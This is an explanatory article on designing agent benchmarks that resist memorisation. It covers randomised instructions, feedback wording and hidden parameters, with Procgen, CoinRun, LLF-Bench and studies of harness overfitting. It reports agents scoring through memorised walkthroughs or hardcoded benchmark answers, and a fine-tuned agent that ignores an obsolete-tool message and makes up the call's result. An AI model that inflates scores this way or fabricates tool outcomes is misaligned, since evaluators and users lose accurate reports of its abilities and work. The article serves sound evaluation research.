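# Randomising instructions, feedback wording and hidden environment parameters in benchmarks for learning agents

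## What an agent can memorise when every episode is the same

A benchmark for learning agents is a set of simulated tasks that measures whether a program improves at a task by acting and using the results. If the task is the same on every run, a program can score well either by working out what to do or by having the answer beforehand. Designers try to tell these apart by randomising some part of the task each time it restarts, such as the wording of the instructions, the wording of the feedback on the program's actions, or a hidden fact that success depends on. The practice developed in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, and designers now also apply it to agents built on large language models.

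The vocabulary also comes from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) set out a scheme for a widely used software library in which an agent acts in an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library's successor. Calling `reset` puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode, and calling `step` carries out one action. The episode ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a step limit.

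An example environment is a maze of nine rooms in a three-by-three square, with open doors between neighbouring rooms. The agent starts in the middle room and has four moves. At the start it reads the instruction "Find the exit", and after every move it reads a line of feedback. The exit is in the north-east corner, so after a move north from the middle room the feedback is "The exit is to the east of you". The agent isn't told in advance which corner holds the exit. A fact that the agent has to find out, like this one, is a latent parameter.

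Suppose that the exit of a maze never moves. An agent that learns might go north, read that the exit is to the east, go east and be out. A script that goes north and then east without reading anything also gets out in two moves. Both have the same score and the same moves, so a full record of the episode would not show which one had learned. On harder tasks the script does better because it makes no exploratory moves, as Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues pointed out in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Some existing tools produce environments with fixed starting points. *pyRDDLGym* (2022), for example, describes a tool for turning formally written planning problems into environments. The tool's reset has no randomness, so a user who wants a different starting point has to build a new environment.

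If the reset now picks one of the four corners at random, the script gets out in a quarter of the episodes. A fixed policy, which is chosen before the draw and ignores whatever the episode reveals, can pass through at most two corners in four moves, so it gets out at most half the time. The learner always gets out, because the first line of feedback gives the direction and every corner is then at most three moves away.

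A number called the seed determines all the random choices, so anyone can use the same seed to reproduce an episode. The Farama Foundation's *Utility functions*, a page of the Gymnasium documentation, explains that the library generates a random seed if the user supplies none. If a developer passes the same seed at every reset, the exit is in the same place in every episode.

### Weights, harness and pretraining data

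In real agents, the memorised answer can be in the model's weights, in material the developer has added around the model, or in the pretraining data, and it is rarely as simple as a two-move script. Resampling the task at each reset has a different effect in each case.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that much of the field trained and tested agents on exactly the same environment, typically an Atari game or a simulated robot. The resulting policies, or rules for picking the next action, did badly in slightly altered environments. They often failed when only the random seed for the starting position was new. Randomisation handles this case most directly, because testing on newly drawn environments exposes a memorised route, and training on many different ones makes memorising harder.

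A developer can write a benchmark's answers into an agent's harness, the prompts, memory, tools and code that turn a language model into an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) called this a much more serious problem than test questions leaking into training data, and noted that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Its example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline from the WebArena paper, with the help of policies hardcoded for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, it reached a user's profile by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. Hardcoding made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to solve known tasks, but it makes the score a poor guide for anyone choosing an agent for other websites.

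Developers have since begun to hand this tuning to software that reads an agent's transcripts and scores and then rewrites the harness. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) describe how one such optimiser, GEPA, expanded a prompt from 5 lines to 103 by adding lessons named after individual tasks. The pass rate on the 12 tuning tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on a wider set of 22 tasks the tuned agent scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for the untuned one. The prompt is better evidence of memorisation than these scores. With two runs per task, the gain is only two runs out of 24 and the loss one run out of 44, and the researchers work for a company whose own optimiser won the comparison.

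A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for tuning harnesses, 10 for choosing the best one and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the pass rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

Harness tuning can also produce gains that carry over to similar tasks, so not all of it is memorising. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned on three tasks raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but brought no clear gain on unrelated families of tasks.

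How much of this a redraw would catch depends on what the harness has stored. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a shortcut tied to one task, such as recognising a question's ID and opening the right document, from one that works across the whole benchmark. In OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, 95.2% of the statements of units come directly before a table, so a harness can direct the model to the line above the table. This shortcut works just as well on questions nobody used for tuning, so exposing it takes a new layout rather than new tasks.

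When Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tool output on 21 programming tasks, one tuned harness kept only 3.81 of the 8.57 percentage points it had gained. The loss is equivalent to one task out of 21, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a harness could plausibly come to rely on these details, in which case moving a maze's exit is not enough if the maze is always described in the same way.

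Pretraining data is the hardest of the three to address, because the benchmark's designer controls neither the text nor the training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a notice about a benchmark of real software bugs, reported that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for certain tasks. Text adventures have the same problem. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-6 Astra on 54 games written by people, including Zork. The summary of the model's reasoning on the first step of Zork reads "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui, Yuan and colleagues accept that part of the score on these games comes from carrying out a remembered plan. They also observe that earlier models would start on a remembered sequence and get stuck in loops after the first death or surprise, while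 GPT-6 Astra returns to the plan and finishes it. The score therefore reflects both memory and skill, in unknown proportions.

Rewording might weaken this kind of memory. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose dialogue is widely available online, and found that models scored higher the more their output resembled transcripts posted by fans. The correlation disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly. Because they made all three changes together, the effect can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone. A model may also still remember the plot even if it no longer quotes the dialogue.

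Redrawing the hidden parameters for each episode is the stronger remedy. If the rooms of Zork connected differently in every episode, a walkthrough stored in the model's weights would be useless. But Zork has no generator, a program that produces new instances and texts from probability distributions, so Cui and colleagues ask for newly written games that are not released publicly. Even with a generator, what a model has learned about a game's rules still applies in every new instance.

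### Generalising is not the same as learning during the test

An agent that succeeds in a maze it has never seen may still have learned nothing there. If a lamp above the exit is visible from the middle room, an agent could learn during training to walk towards the lamp, and then get out of every new maze without reading any feedback. Another agent, without this habit, could get out every time by reading the feedback. The first agent generalises, because a policy it learned earlier works on a new instance, while the second learns during the test, because its success depends on information from the episode. Putting the exit in a random corner stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves, but these two agents would still get identical scores.

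Kirk and colleagues limit their survey to the first ability, which they call zero-shot generalisation. Their definition rules out any training on the test instances and counts only the return within a single episode. It allows a policy to use everything it has seen so far in that episode, so a generalisation score can include some learning during the test. To isolate the second ability, an experimenter needs a comparison condition in which the agent cannot learn. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways of adapting with an agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next, using 109 tasks from four environments. It scores each agent on a task before the agent may adapt to that task. If an adapting agent scores higher than the one that keeps nothing, its experience on earlier tasks must have helped.

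A note on how a game works is a product of learning if the agent writes it during the test, but a memorised answer if a developer puts it in the prompt beforehand. Where the note is stored matters little to this distinction. Wang and colleagues, who found no gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, also let agents rewrite their own harness while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when the agent could add memory notes, skills and tools as it played.

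### The generalisation gap, and why one context cannot show it

Kirk and colleagues give the idea of "the same task with different hidden facts" a formal shape. They start from a Markov decision process, which consists of

- a set of states (in the maze, the room the agent is in) and a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action;
- a rule for rewards, and a distribution over starting states.

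A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, c, and a probability distribution over contexts, p(c), to an ordinary Markov decision process. At reset, the software draws c from p(c) and then draws a starting state that may depend on c. The context may also change the rewards, the effects of actions and what the agent observes, but it must stay fixed for the whole episode. It can be a seed, an ID or a list of parameters. In the maze, it is the corner with the exit. If the agent can't observe c, it has to infer it, and c then contains the latent parameters.

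Ordinary noise does not count as context here. If a slippery floor makes some moves fail, every episode looks different, but the exit stays in the same place. The agent can still follow a stored table of moves, such as north from the middle room and east from the north room, without learning anything.

Write J(π, c) for the average score of policy π in context c. Choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and average J over each set, weighting the contexts by their probability. The generalisation gap is the difference:

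gap(π) = mean of J(π, c) over training contexts − mean of J(π, c) over unseen contexts

Suppose an agent trains with the exit in the north-east only, is tested on the other three corners, and scores 1 for getting out and 0 for failing. The script scores 1 in training and 0 in testing, a gap of 1. A fixed policy that visits the north-east and then the south-east corner scores 1 in training and 1/3 in testing, a gap of 2/3. The agent that reads the feedback has a gap of 0, but so does an agent that picks doors at random, which finds any given corner within four moves with probability 5/18, or about 28%. Kirk and colleagues warn of this problem, and add that a gap can also look small because the test contexts happen to be easier. They recommend reporting the gap next to the test score, never in place of it. The gap also doesn't separate the two abilities of the previous section, since the agent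 that follows the lamp and the agent that reads the feedback both have a gap of 0.

With a single context, c*, there are no unseen contexts, so the second mean is undefined. Using c* for both terms makes the gap J(π, c*) − J(π, c*) = 0 for every policy, whether it follows a script or learns. Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of J(π, c*) but doesn't measure performance in any other context.

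So the designer needs more contexts, and can get them by redrawing three things at reset. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, built a benchmark for learning from written feedback that can redraw all three:

- The instruction. The software picks a phrasing from a template pool, a finite set of prepared texts with the same meaning. If the score falls, the prompt or the model depended on one particular wording. The maze script passes this test untouched, because it never reads the instruction.
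- The feedback text. Rewording it exposes harness code that searches for a set phrase such as "to the south-west", and models that cope only with the phrasing they know. A steady score is ambiguous here, since an agent that ignores feedback will have one too.
- The latent parameters. Moving the exit exposes a stored route whether it sits in the weights, the harness or the pretraining data, provided that there are more possible exits than a fixed policy can visit before the step limit.

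## How much variety in training it takes before memorising stops working

A maze whose exit can be in any of four corners has only four instances, and a neural network can memorise far more than four. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups measured how many instances it takes before an agent learns the rule instead of memorising. They trained agents on a limited number of instances, tested them on new ones and looked for the number at which the generalisation gap closed. It ranged from a handful to more than 60,000, depending on the task. All of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, though some of the lessons do.

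### Counting levels

Most of these studies call an instance a level, and a seed determines what the level contains. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. Their tasks were mostly simple physics simulations, in which the seed sets little more than a starting position or the place of a target. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, about ten training seeds were enough. In Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, the average test score rose from −101 with one training seed to −75 with two and −53 with five, then hardly changed (−50 with 100 seeds).

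The researchers then made Thrower slightly harder by placing five boxes at random and telling the agent which one was the target. Agents overfitted even with 100 training seeds. On a task with real images, in which the agent uncovers a handwritten digit piece by piece and must name it, a gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 images.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed that agents can score perfectly in training and still do badly on new levels. The agents moved around a grid collecting objects. Two objects were worth +1 each, two were worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ended the episode, so the best possible score was 2.1. In the simplest version, an empty nine-by-nine room, agents reached 2.1 in training whether they trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. On new levels, they averaged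 −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively.

To measure how much this small network from 2018 could memorise, the researchers removed the rule. In each training level, they flipped the sign of every object's reward with probability 0.5, and the level's seed fixed the result. These signs are latent parameters in the sense used here. The agent could see the objects but not their signs, so it could do well only by remembering the level. With 1,000 such levels, agents memorised enough to score 2.0 in training, but they scored −0.1 on new, unaltered levels. With 10,000 levels, the training score fell to 1.2, but that is still far above what an agent without memorised answers could get.

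Agents with a greater capacity to memorise did not generalise worse. A larger network of the same type memorised more of the 10,000 random levels, scoring 1.6 instead of 1.2 on them. It also did better on the normal game, scoring 1.4 instead of 1.2 on new levels after training on 100. The researchers suggest that generalisation depends on how well the network's design fits the task. Their convolutional networks process an object in the same way wherever it appears, which suits a game in which an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

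Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) plotted training and test scores against the number of training levels in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far end. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They did the same with random mazes, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it and has to explore. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first on training levels and then on new ones.

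| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | Random mazes, larger network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

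In CoinRun, the larger network had nearly closed the gap at 4,000 levels, while the small one needed about 16,000. In the mazes, the gap was still sizeable at 20,000 levels and fell below one percentage point only at 64,000. Of these tasks, the mazes are the most like a benchmark with a hidden layout, because the agent has to find out during the episode where things are. That may be why so many levels were needed, but the network's memory component is another possible reason, because Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues were unsure how well it suited the task.

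The best-known figure from this period is the 500 training levels recommended for Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that closing the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones could take as many as 10,000 levels. They recommended 500 for routine testing because training agents on every size of level set takes a lot of compute, and 500 is near the point where generalisation begins. Agents still overfit heavily at 500 levels in most of the games, so the setting is useful for measuring whether a new method reduces memorisation, but it was never meant to be enough to prevent it.

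The same researchers also had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, without any redrawing. Agents moved on after each success and started again from the first level after a failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Why noise is a poor substitute

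Memorisation worked well on Atari games, so researchers had tried to counter it by adding noise. An algorithm called Brute, which searches for a successful sequence of actions and replays it without using the screen as input, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Two kinds of noise make a replayed sequence soon go wrong. With random starts, the agent begins each episode in a different place. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, typically with a probability of 0.25.

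A trained network normally stores something closer to a table of moves for each position than a fixed sequence, so an agent that noise pushes off its path can carry on from wherever it ends up. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested this by running overfitted agents on the levels they had trained on, with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the simplest mazes the scores stayed high, although the same agents failed on new levels.

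The researchers also followed individual agents step by step. One agent, trained on only ten levels, tried to go right, but the environment repeated its previous move and sent it up. It stepped back down and went on to collect everything of value. In another run, it collected everything of value even though the environment repeated its previous move 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that consecutive situations are usually similar, so an action chosen for one is often still useful in the next.

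Random starts were better at exposing an agent that had memorised a route. When the same agent started in a distant part of a tunnel maze that it had trained on, it stayed stuck in a corner until the 200 steps ran out. An agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards did not get stuck, because it had learned to find its way around a maze, even though it had also memorised which objects gave rewards. Random starts therefore can't expose an agent that has memorised the latent parameters.

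Adding noise during training can reduce memorisation, but a designer can't rely on it, and it doesn't replace a test on new levels. In the maze experiments, noise raised test scores a little, but agents still learned the random rewards almost perfectly in the simplest rooms. In CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on 500 levels. This improved generalisation more than any of the standard remedies they tried, such as randomly covering parts of the image, but they expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments.

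Redrawing a level's layout usually makes a memorised answer wrong, whereas adding noise leaves it right because the context hasn't changed. Each extra training level also adds to what the agent would have to memorise, while a rule that covers all levels stays the same length. With enough levels, the rule becomes easier to learn than the separate answers, if such a rule exists. The mazes with random rewards had no such rule, and agents kept memorising as much as they could. If the supply of levels is unlimited, levels almost never repeat, so the training score already measures performance on new levels, although the agent may still overfit to the program that generates them.

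### Language-model agents: new tasks and new environments

Levels are harder to define for agents built on language models. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for three things: collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. An agent that can handle new tasks may still fail when the rules change.

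In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a language model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The five environments were an online shop (WebShop), a quiz with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

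The models transferred well from easy to hard tasks within one environment. The researchers classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. After training on easy WebShop tasks alone, that model's score on hard test tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. In TextCraft, 235 easy tasks were enough to raise its score on hard ones from 16.0 to 47.4. These figures compare scores before and after training and don't measure generalisation gaps, and some of the improvement may come from learning the particular shop or game.

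Much less carried over between environments. On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Transfer was best where two environments called for a similar skill. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to write better search queries.

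Training on BabyAI also lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. In their account, the model came to depend on the list and then failed in environments without one. Training without the list would directly test this explanation. If it is right, more BabyAI tasks wouldn't have helped, because they all include the list.

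Adding a second environment did not reliably solve the problem either. The 7B model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training on TextCraft, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, scores on unseen environments similarly fell during training while scores in the training environments rose.

### Agents memorise what stays the same

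Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence under more controlled conditions, in a problem setting they call OpenAgent. They built a small simulated map service with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. The places had random names and numbers, and the training and test sets had no places in common, so an agent couldn't memorise the answers. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 6,050 tasks, one by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples) and the other by reinforcement learning. Both kept improving and did well on the new places as long as the tools worked as before.

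Next, the researchers changed things that had stayed the same throughout training:

- The queries. They made requests vague or buried them in irrelevant detail, and both agents lost accuracy.
- The tools. They kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. The supervised agent often called it anyway, while the other agent was more likely to follow the new description. When they reversed the order in which two tools had to be used, both agents did much worse, and often acted as if the old order still held.
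- The observations. They made a tool return a message that it was obsolete, together with the name of a replacement. The reinforcement-learning agent switched. The supervised agent tended to carry on as if the call had worked, and made up the result.

Failure to act on such a message is a serious flaw in an agent that is supposed to learn from feedback, and fine-tuning seems to have made it worse. The untrained model lost 8.5 points of accuracy on the redirection test, while the supervised agent lost 45.3 after training. The untrained model may have had less accuracy to lose, but Lv and colleagues also give the plausible explanation that every tool call in the worked examples succeeds, so an agent can imitate them perfectly without checking whether a call has worked.

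Their remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, replaces 30% of the worked examples with altered copies. Some copies contain an unexpected message followed by the right reaction. Others contain an error that makes the task impossible, followed by a refusal. In the rest, the tools have new names and reworded descriptions, which is the same idea as training on several phrasings of an instruction. The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unaltered environment.

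| Training examples | Familiar tool forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With unexpected messages | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

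Each alteration mainly repaired the weakness it targeted. For example, training with impossible tasks taught the agent to refuse but did little for its handling of redirections. The researchers generated the alterations without reference to the specific variations in the test set, but the unexpected messages in training include redirections to another tool, so that part of the test resembles the training. The rewording result is stronger evidence of generalisation, because rewording also helped with the reversed order of tools, a different kind of change.

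### What the old counts can tell us about pretrained models

A language model trained in a single world can learn how to search instead of just memorising that world's facts, even though 500 levels are too few to prevent memorising in CoinRun. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents to answer questions about one invented universe whose facts stayed fixed, then tested them in a newly generated universe of the same size and in another ten times larger. The agents did about as well in the first new universe as in the old one, and slightly worse in the larger one.

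One reason is that a pretrained model can already read a question and use search results, whereas the networks in CoinRun had to learn to recognise a wall from the same levels on which they learned to play. Another reason is that a universe contains facts for many different questions, so it isn't equivalent to a single level. These agents trained on one instance if we count universes, but on a great many if we count questions.

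Studies that count whole environments don't give a threshold either. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from training on 50, 75 and 85 simulated tool environments, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the first increase was 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected anyway. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), concludes that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of environments, and that the gains soon level off if the environments are too alike.

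*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) also suggests that variety can matter more than quantity. A Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds generalised better to mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. But the two sets also differ in origin, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to variety. Training often keeps the same harness throughout, even when tasks and environments vary, and *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes varying the harness too.

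The old experiments are still a good guide to what raises or lowers the number of training instances needed. The number rose when one more thing varied, as in Thrower with five boxes, and was highest in the mazes that agents had to explore. It fell with a better network, so a pretrained model might need far fewer instances than a network trained from scratch. But a pretrained model can also memorise far more, and even the small maze networks memorised a thousand arbitrary levels. The CoinRun curve doesn't show which effect will be larger for a given model and task. The recent studies don't settle this either, because the fine-tuning and OpenAgent results come from 2024 Qwen2.5 models, which are much weaker than current agents.

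To find out how many draws are enough, a benchmark designer has to train or tune the agent on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws and test it on unseen ones. The designer has to do this separately for each thing that can vary. The supervised agent in the map service would have passed such a test for new places but failed it for new tool descriptions.

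## What LLF-Bench draws at each reset

LLF-Bench (Learning from Language Feedback) can redraw the instruction, the feedback text and the latent parameters. Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Stanford released it in December 2023. The agent isn't supposed to see a numerical reward. They list 16 earlier environments and benchmarks that involve language, of which only MiniWoB++ varied its wording, and only in the observations.

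The first design choice in LLF-Bench was to make the instruction part of the environment. Many language-model agents at the time relied on prompts that their developers had written for one task. Such prompts can overfit to the benchmark, which Cheng and colleagues call prompt hacking. In LLF-Bench, the environment supplies the goal, the meaning of each action and the format of a valid reply. The developer only has to pass this text to the model, so the same agent can write a poem, search a maze and move a robot arm.

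This makes task-specific prompts unnecessary but doesn't prevent them. Cheng and colleagues can only recommend against inspecting the instructions and fitting agents to them. The code is public, so a developer could still add hints for each task to the harness, as STeP's developers did for WebArena.

### One episode, step by step

LLF-Bench uses the same `reset` and `step` calls as Gymnasium. The pseudocode below runs one episode of its grid world, in which the agent moves from room to room in search of treasure. The comments describe what the environment does during each call.

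```
env = make("llf-gridworld-v0", instruction_type="b", feedback_type="a")

text = env.reset(seed=7)
    # draw the latent parameters: which rooms connect
    # draw an instruction template and fill in its gaps

score = 0
repeat
    action = agent(text)
    text, reward, terminated, truncated = env.step(action)
        # move the agent
        # draw a feedback template and fill in its gaps
    score = score + reward      # for the evaluator only
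until terminated or truncated
```

The episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure (`terminated`) or runs out of steps (`truncated`). The environment normally gives the instruction only at the reset and feedback only after a step, so the agent has to remember the instruction. The `step` call returns the reward to the program that runs the agent, so whoever writes that program has to hide the reward from the agent.

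The seed determines both the template and the hidden facts, so episodes with different seeds can differ in both. If an agent does worse with seed 8 than with seed 7, the map may be harder or the phrasing less familiar. To separate these effects, an experimenter can use LLF-Bench's option to select a template, then either change the seed with the template fixed to vary only the map, or change the template with the seed fixed to vary only the wording.

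Cheng and colleagues curated the templates by hand, using some paraphrases from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A program fills in the blanks in each template, so feedback costs almost nothing to produce. MINT, another benchmark from 2023, uses a language model to write its feedback. Cheng and colleagues object that this costs more and makes the evaluation more variable.

### What changes in each of the eight problem sets

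The wording can vary in all eight problem sets, but the facts of the task don't always change. "None named" in the table means that Cheng and colleagues' paper describes no such change, although the underlying simulator may still vary details such as starting positions.

| Problem set | Task | Facts that change at a reset | Facts that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Find the action that pays best | Order of the actions and, in some problems, their rewards | The eight underlying problems |
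| Poem | Write a poem with the right number of syllables in each line | None named | 5-7-5 for a haiku, 5-7-5-7-7 for a tanka |
| Movie recommendation | Recommend titles that suit a user | The user's preferences: film or TV show, period, genre, age restriction | The film database |
| Optimisation | Find the lowest value of a function | None named | The eight functions |
| Parking | Drive a car into a given space | None named | The car's two controls, throttle and steering |
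| Grid world | Find the treasure | Which rooms connect | The four directions, and moves without random errors |
| ALFWorld | Do a household task in a text game | The task and possibly the house | A list of valid actions at every step |
| Meta-World | Handle objects with a robot arm | None named | The 50 tasks and the arm |

Cheng and colleagues intended the instruction and observations to be enough for a person to recognise success, but not enough to work out the best actions without learning. The bandit is a good example. Its instruction names the underlying problem, which comes from a public software library, so a model may already know what kind of rewards to expect. But the environment has shuffled the actions, so the model can't know which one is best until it has tried some or read feedback.

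In the poem tasks, a model that knows the 5-7-5 pattern of a haiku and can count syllables can write a correct poem on its first attempt. In the movie task, the user's preferences change, but the user states them in text, so they are not latent parameters. A model that knows films well might not need feedback. Cheng and colleagues write on the project's website that no language model, however good, can solve the environments that require learning without any learning. This is reasonable for a shuffled bandit, but it doesn't extend to all eight problem sets.

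The paper also gives a horizon of one step for the bandit, poem and movie tasks. If every episode ended after one action and the next reset shuffled a bandit's actions again, the agent could never use its feedback. The horizon probably means only that each choice stands alone, because the agent in the bandit task is told to find the best action over several rounds. An evaluator therefore has to allow several actions for each draw, or reuse the seed. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, gave their prompted agents 20 attempts to satisfy each simulated movie user.

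### Basic, practical and complete instructions

LLF-Bench has three types of instruction, which differ in how much they reveal:

- A basic instruction gives the goal, the possible actions and the format of a reply. In the nine-room maze from the start, it would tell the agent to find the exit and list the four moves.
- A complete instruction adds enough information for a person to work out the best policy reliably, such as the corner with the exit.
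- A practical instruction consists of the basic one plus feedback on earlier actions, such as a note that the exit was to the east after a move north.

All eight problem sets have basic instructions, which are the default, but only the bandit and the grid world have the other two types.

The complete instruction is a useful control because it leaves the agent nothing to discover. If an agent solves 90% of new grid worlds with complete instructions and 40% with basic ones, it can evidently follow a route it knows, so most of its failures with basic instructions come from not finding the route. If it solved only 40% with complete instructions too, the problem would more likely be in how it reads the instruction or carries out its moves. Cheng and colleagues set a similar standard for practical instructions, which is that the agent should match its performance with complete ones as quickly as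 possible.

### How soon an agent has seen every phrasing

For each instruction and each type of feedback, LLF-Bench has about 4 to 20 templates. Suppose that the environment picks one of n instruction templates at each reset, all with the same probability. If the agent has not yet seen k of them, the next one is new with probability k/n, so the agent needs n/k resets on average to see another new one. Adding up these waiting times from k = n down to k = 1 gives the average number of resets until the agent has seen them all:

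n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

An agent needs about 8 resets on average to see all of 4 templates, and about 72 to see all of 20. Most of those resets are spent waiting for the last few templates. With 20 templates, an agent has seen an average of 8 different ones after 10 resets and between 18 and 19 after 50. After those 50 resets, the chance that the next instruction uses a new template is less than 8%.

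An agent exhausts the feedback templates faster because the environment can draw one at every step. A grid-world episode has up to 20 steps, so an agent that receives one type of feedback at every step would typically see all 20 of its phrasings within about four full-length episodes. Combining several types of feedback in one message doesn't help much, because a program that recognises 40 sentences can read all 400 messages formed by pairing sentences from two pools of 20.

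A pool of this size can still catch a prompt or program that works with only one exact sentence. But a developer who runs the benchmark a hundred times will probably have seen every phrasing the final test can contain. To measure how an agent handles unfamiliar wording, an experimenter would have to set some templates aside before development begins.

### Default settings and missing measurements

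Cheng and colleagues do not fully specify which settings are on by default. In their introduction, they call the rewording of instructions and feedback an option. Later, they write that the environments paraphrase instructions by default, and later still that templates vary "when the randomization options are turned on". These statements are compatible if rewording is an option that starts switched on, but they state the default explicitly only for instructions.

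The default for feedback types, which include comments on past actions and suggestions for future ones, is similarly unclear. The introduction describes it as a mix of types, but in the section on the interface it is all the types that an environment supports, and "mix" is a separate setting that picks a random selection at each step. An agent that always gets a suggestion for its next move has an easier task than one that gets it only sometimes. Two research groups that both report "default" results could therefore have run different tests, and readers cannot tell unless the groups also list their settings.

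Cheng and colleagues did not compare any agent with randomisation on and off. Their paper contains no experiments, and the results they added to the project's code repository in 2024 compare language models under two feedback settings. In the "skyline" setting, agents received every type of feedback, which usually gave them all the information needed for a nearly optimal solution. In the "baseline" setting, they received only the reward in words and explanations of which past actions were good or bad.

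Those results can't show whether rewording lowers the score of an agent with a tuned prompt, or whether new room connections reveal that an agent has memorised a route. We also don't know whether the paraphrases are equally easy to follow. Cheng and colleagues justify the rewording with earlier studies in which language models reacted to small changes in a prompt. Those studies were a good reason to include it, but they don't establish how large the effect is in these tasks, especially for current models.

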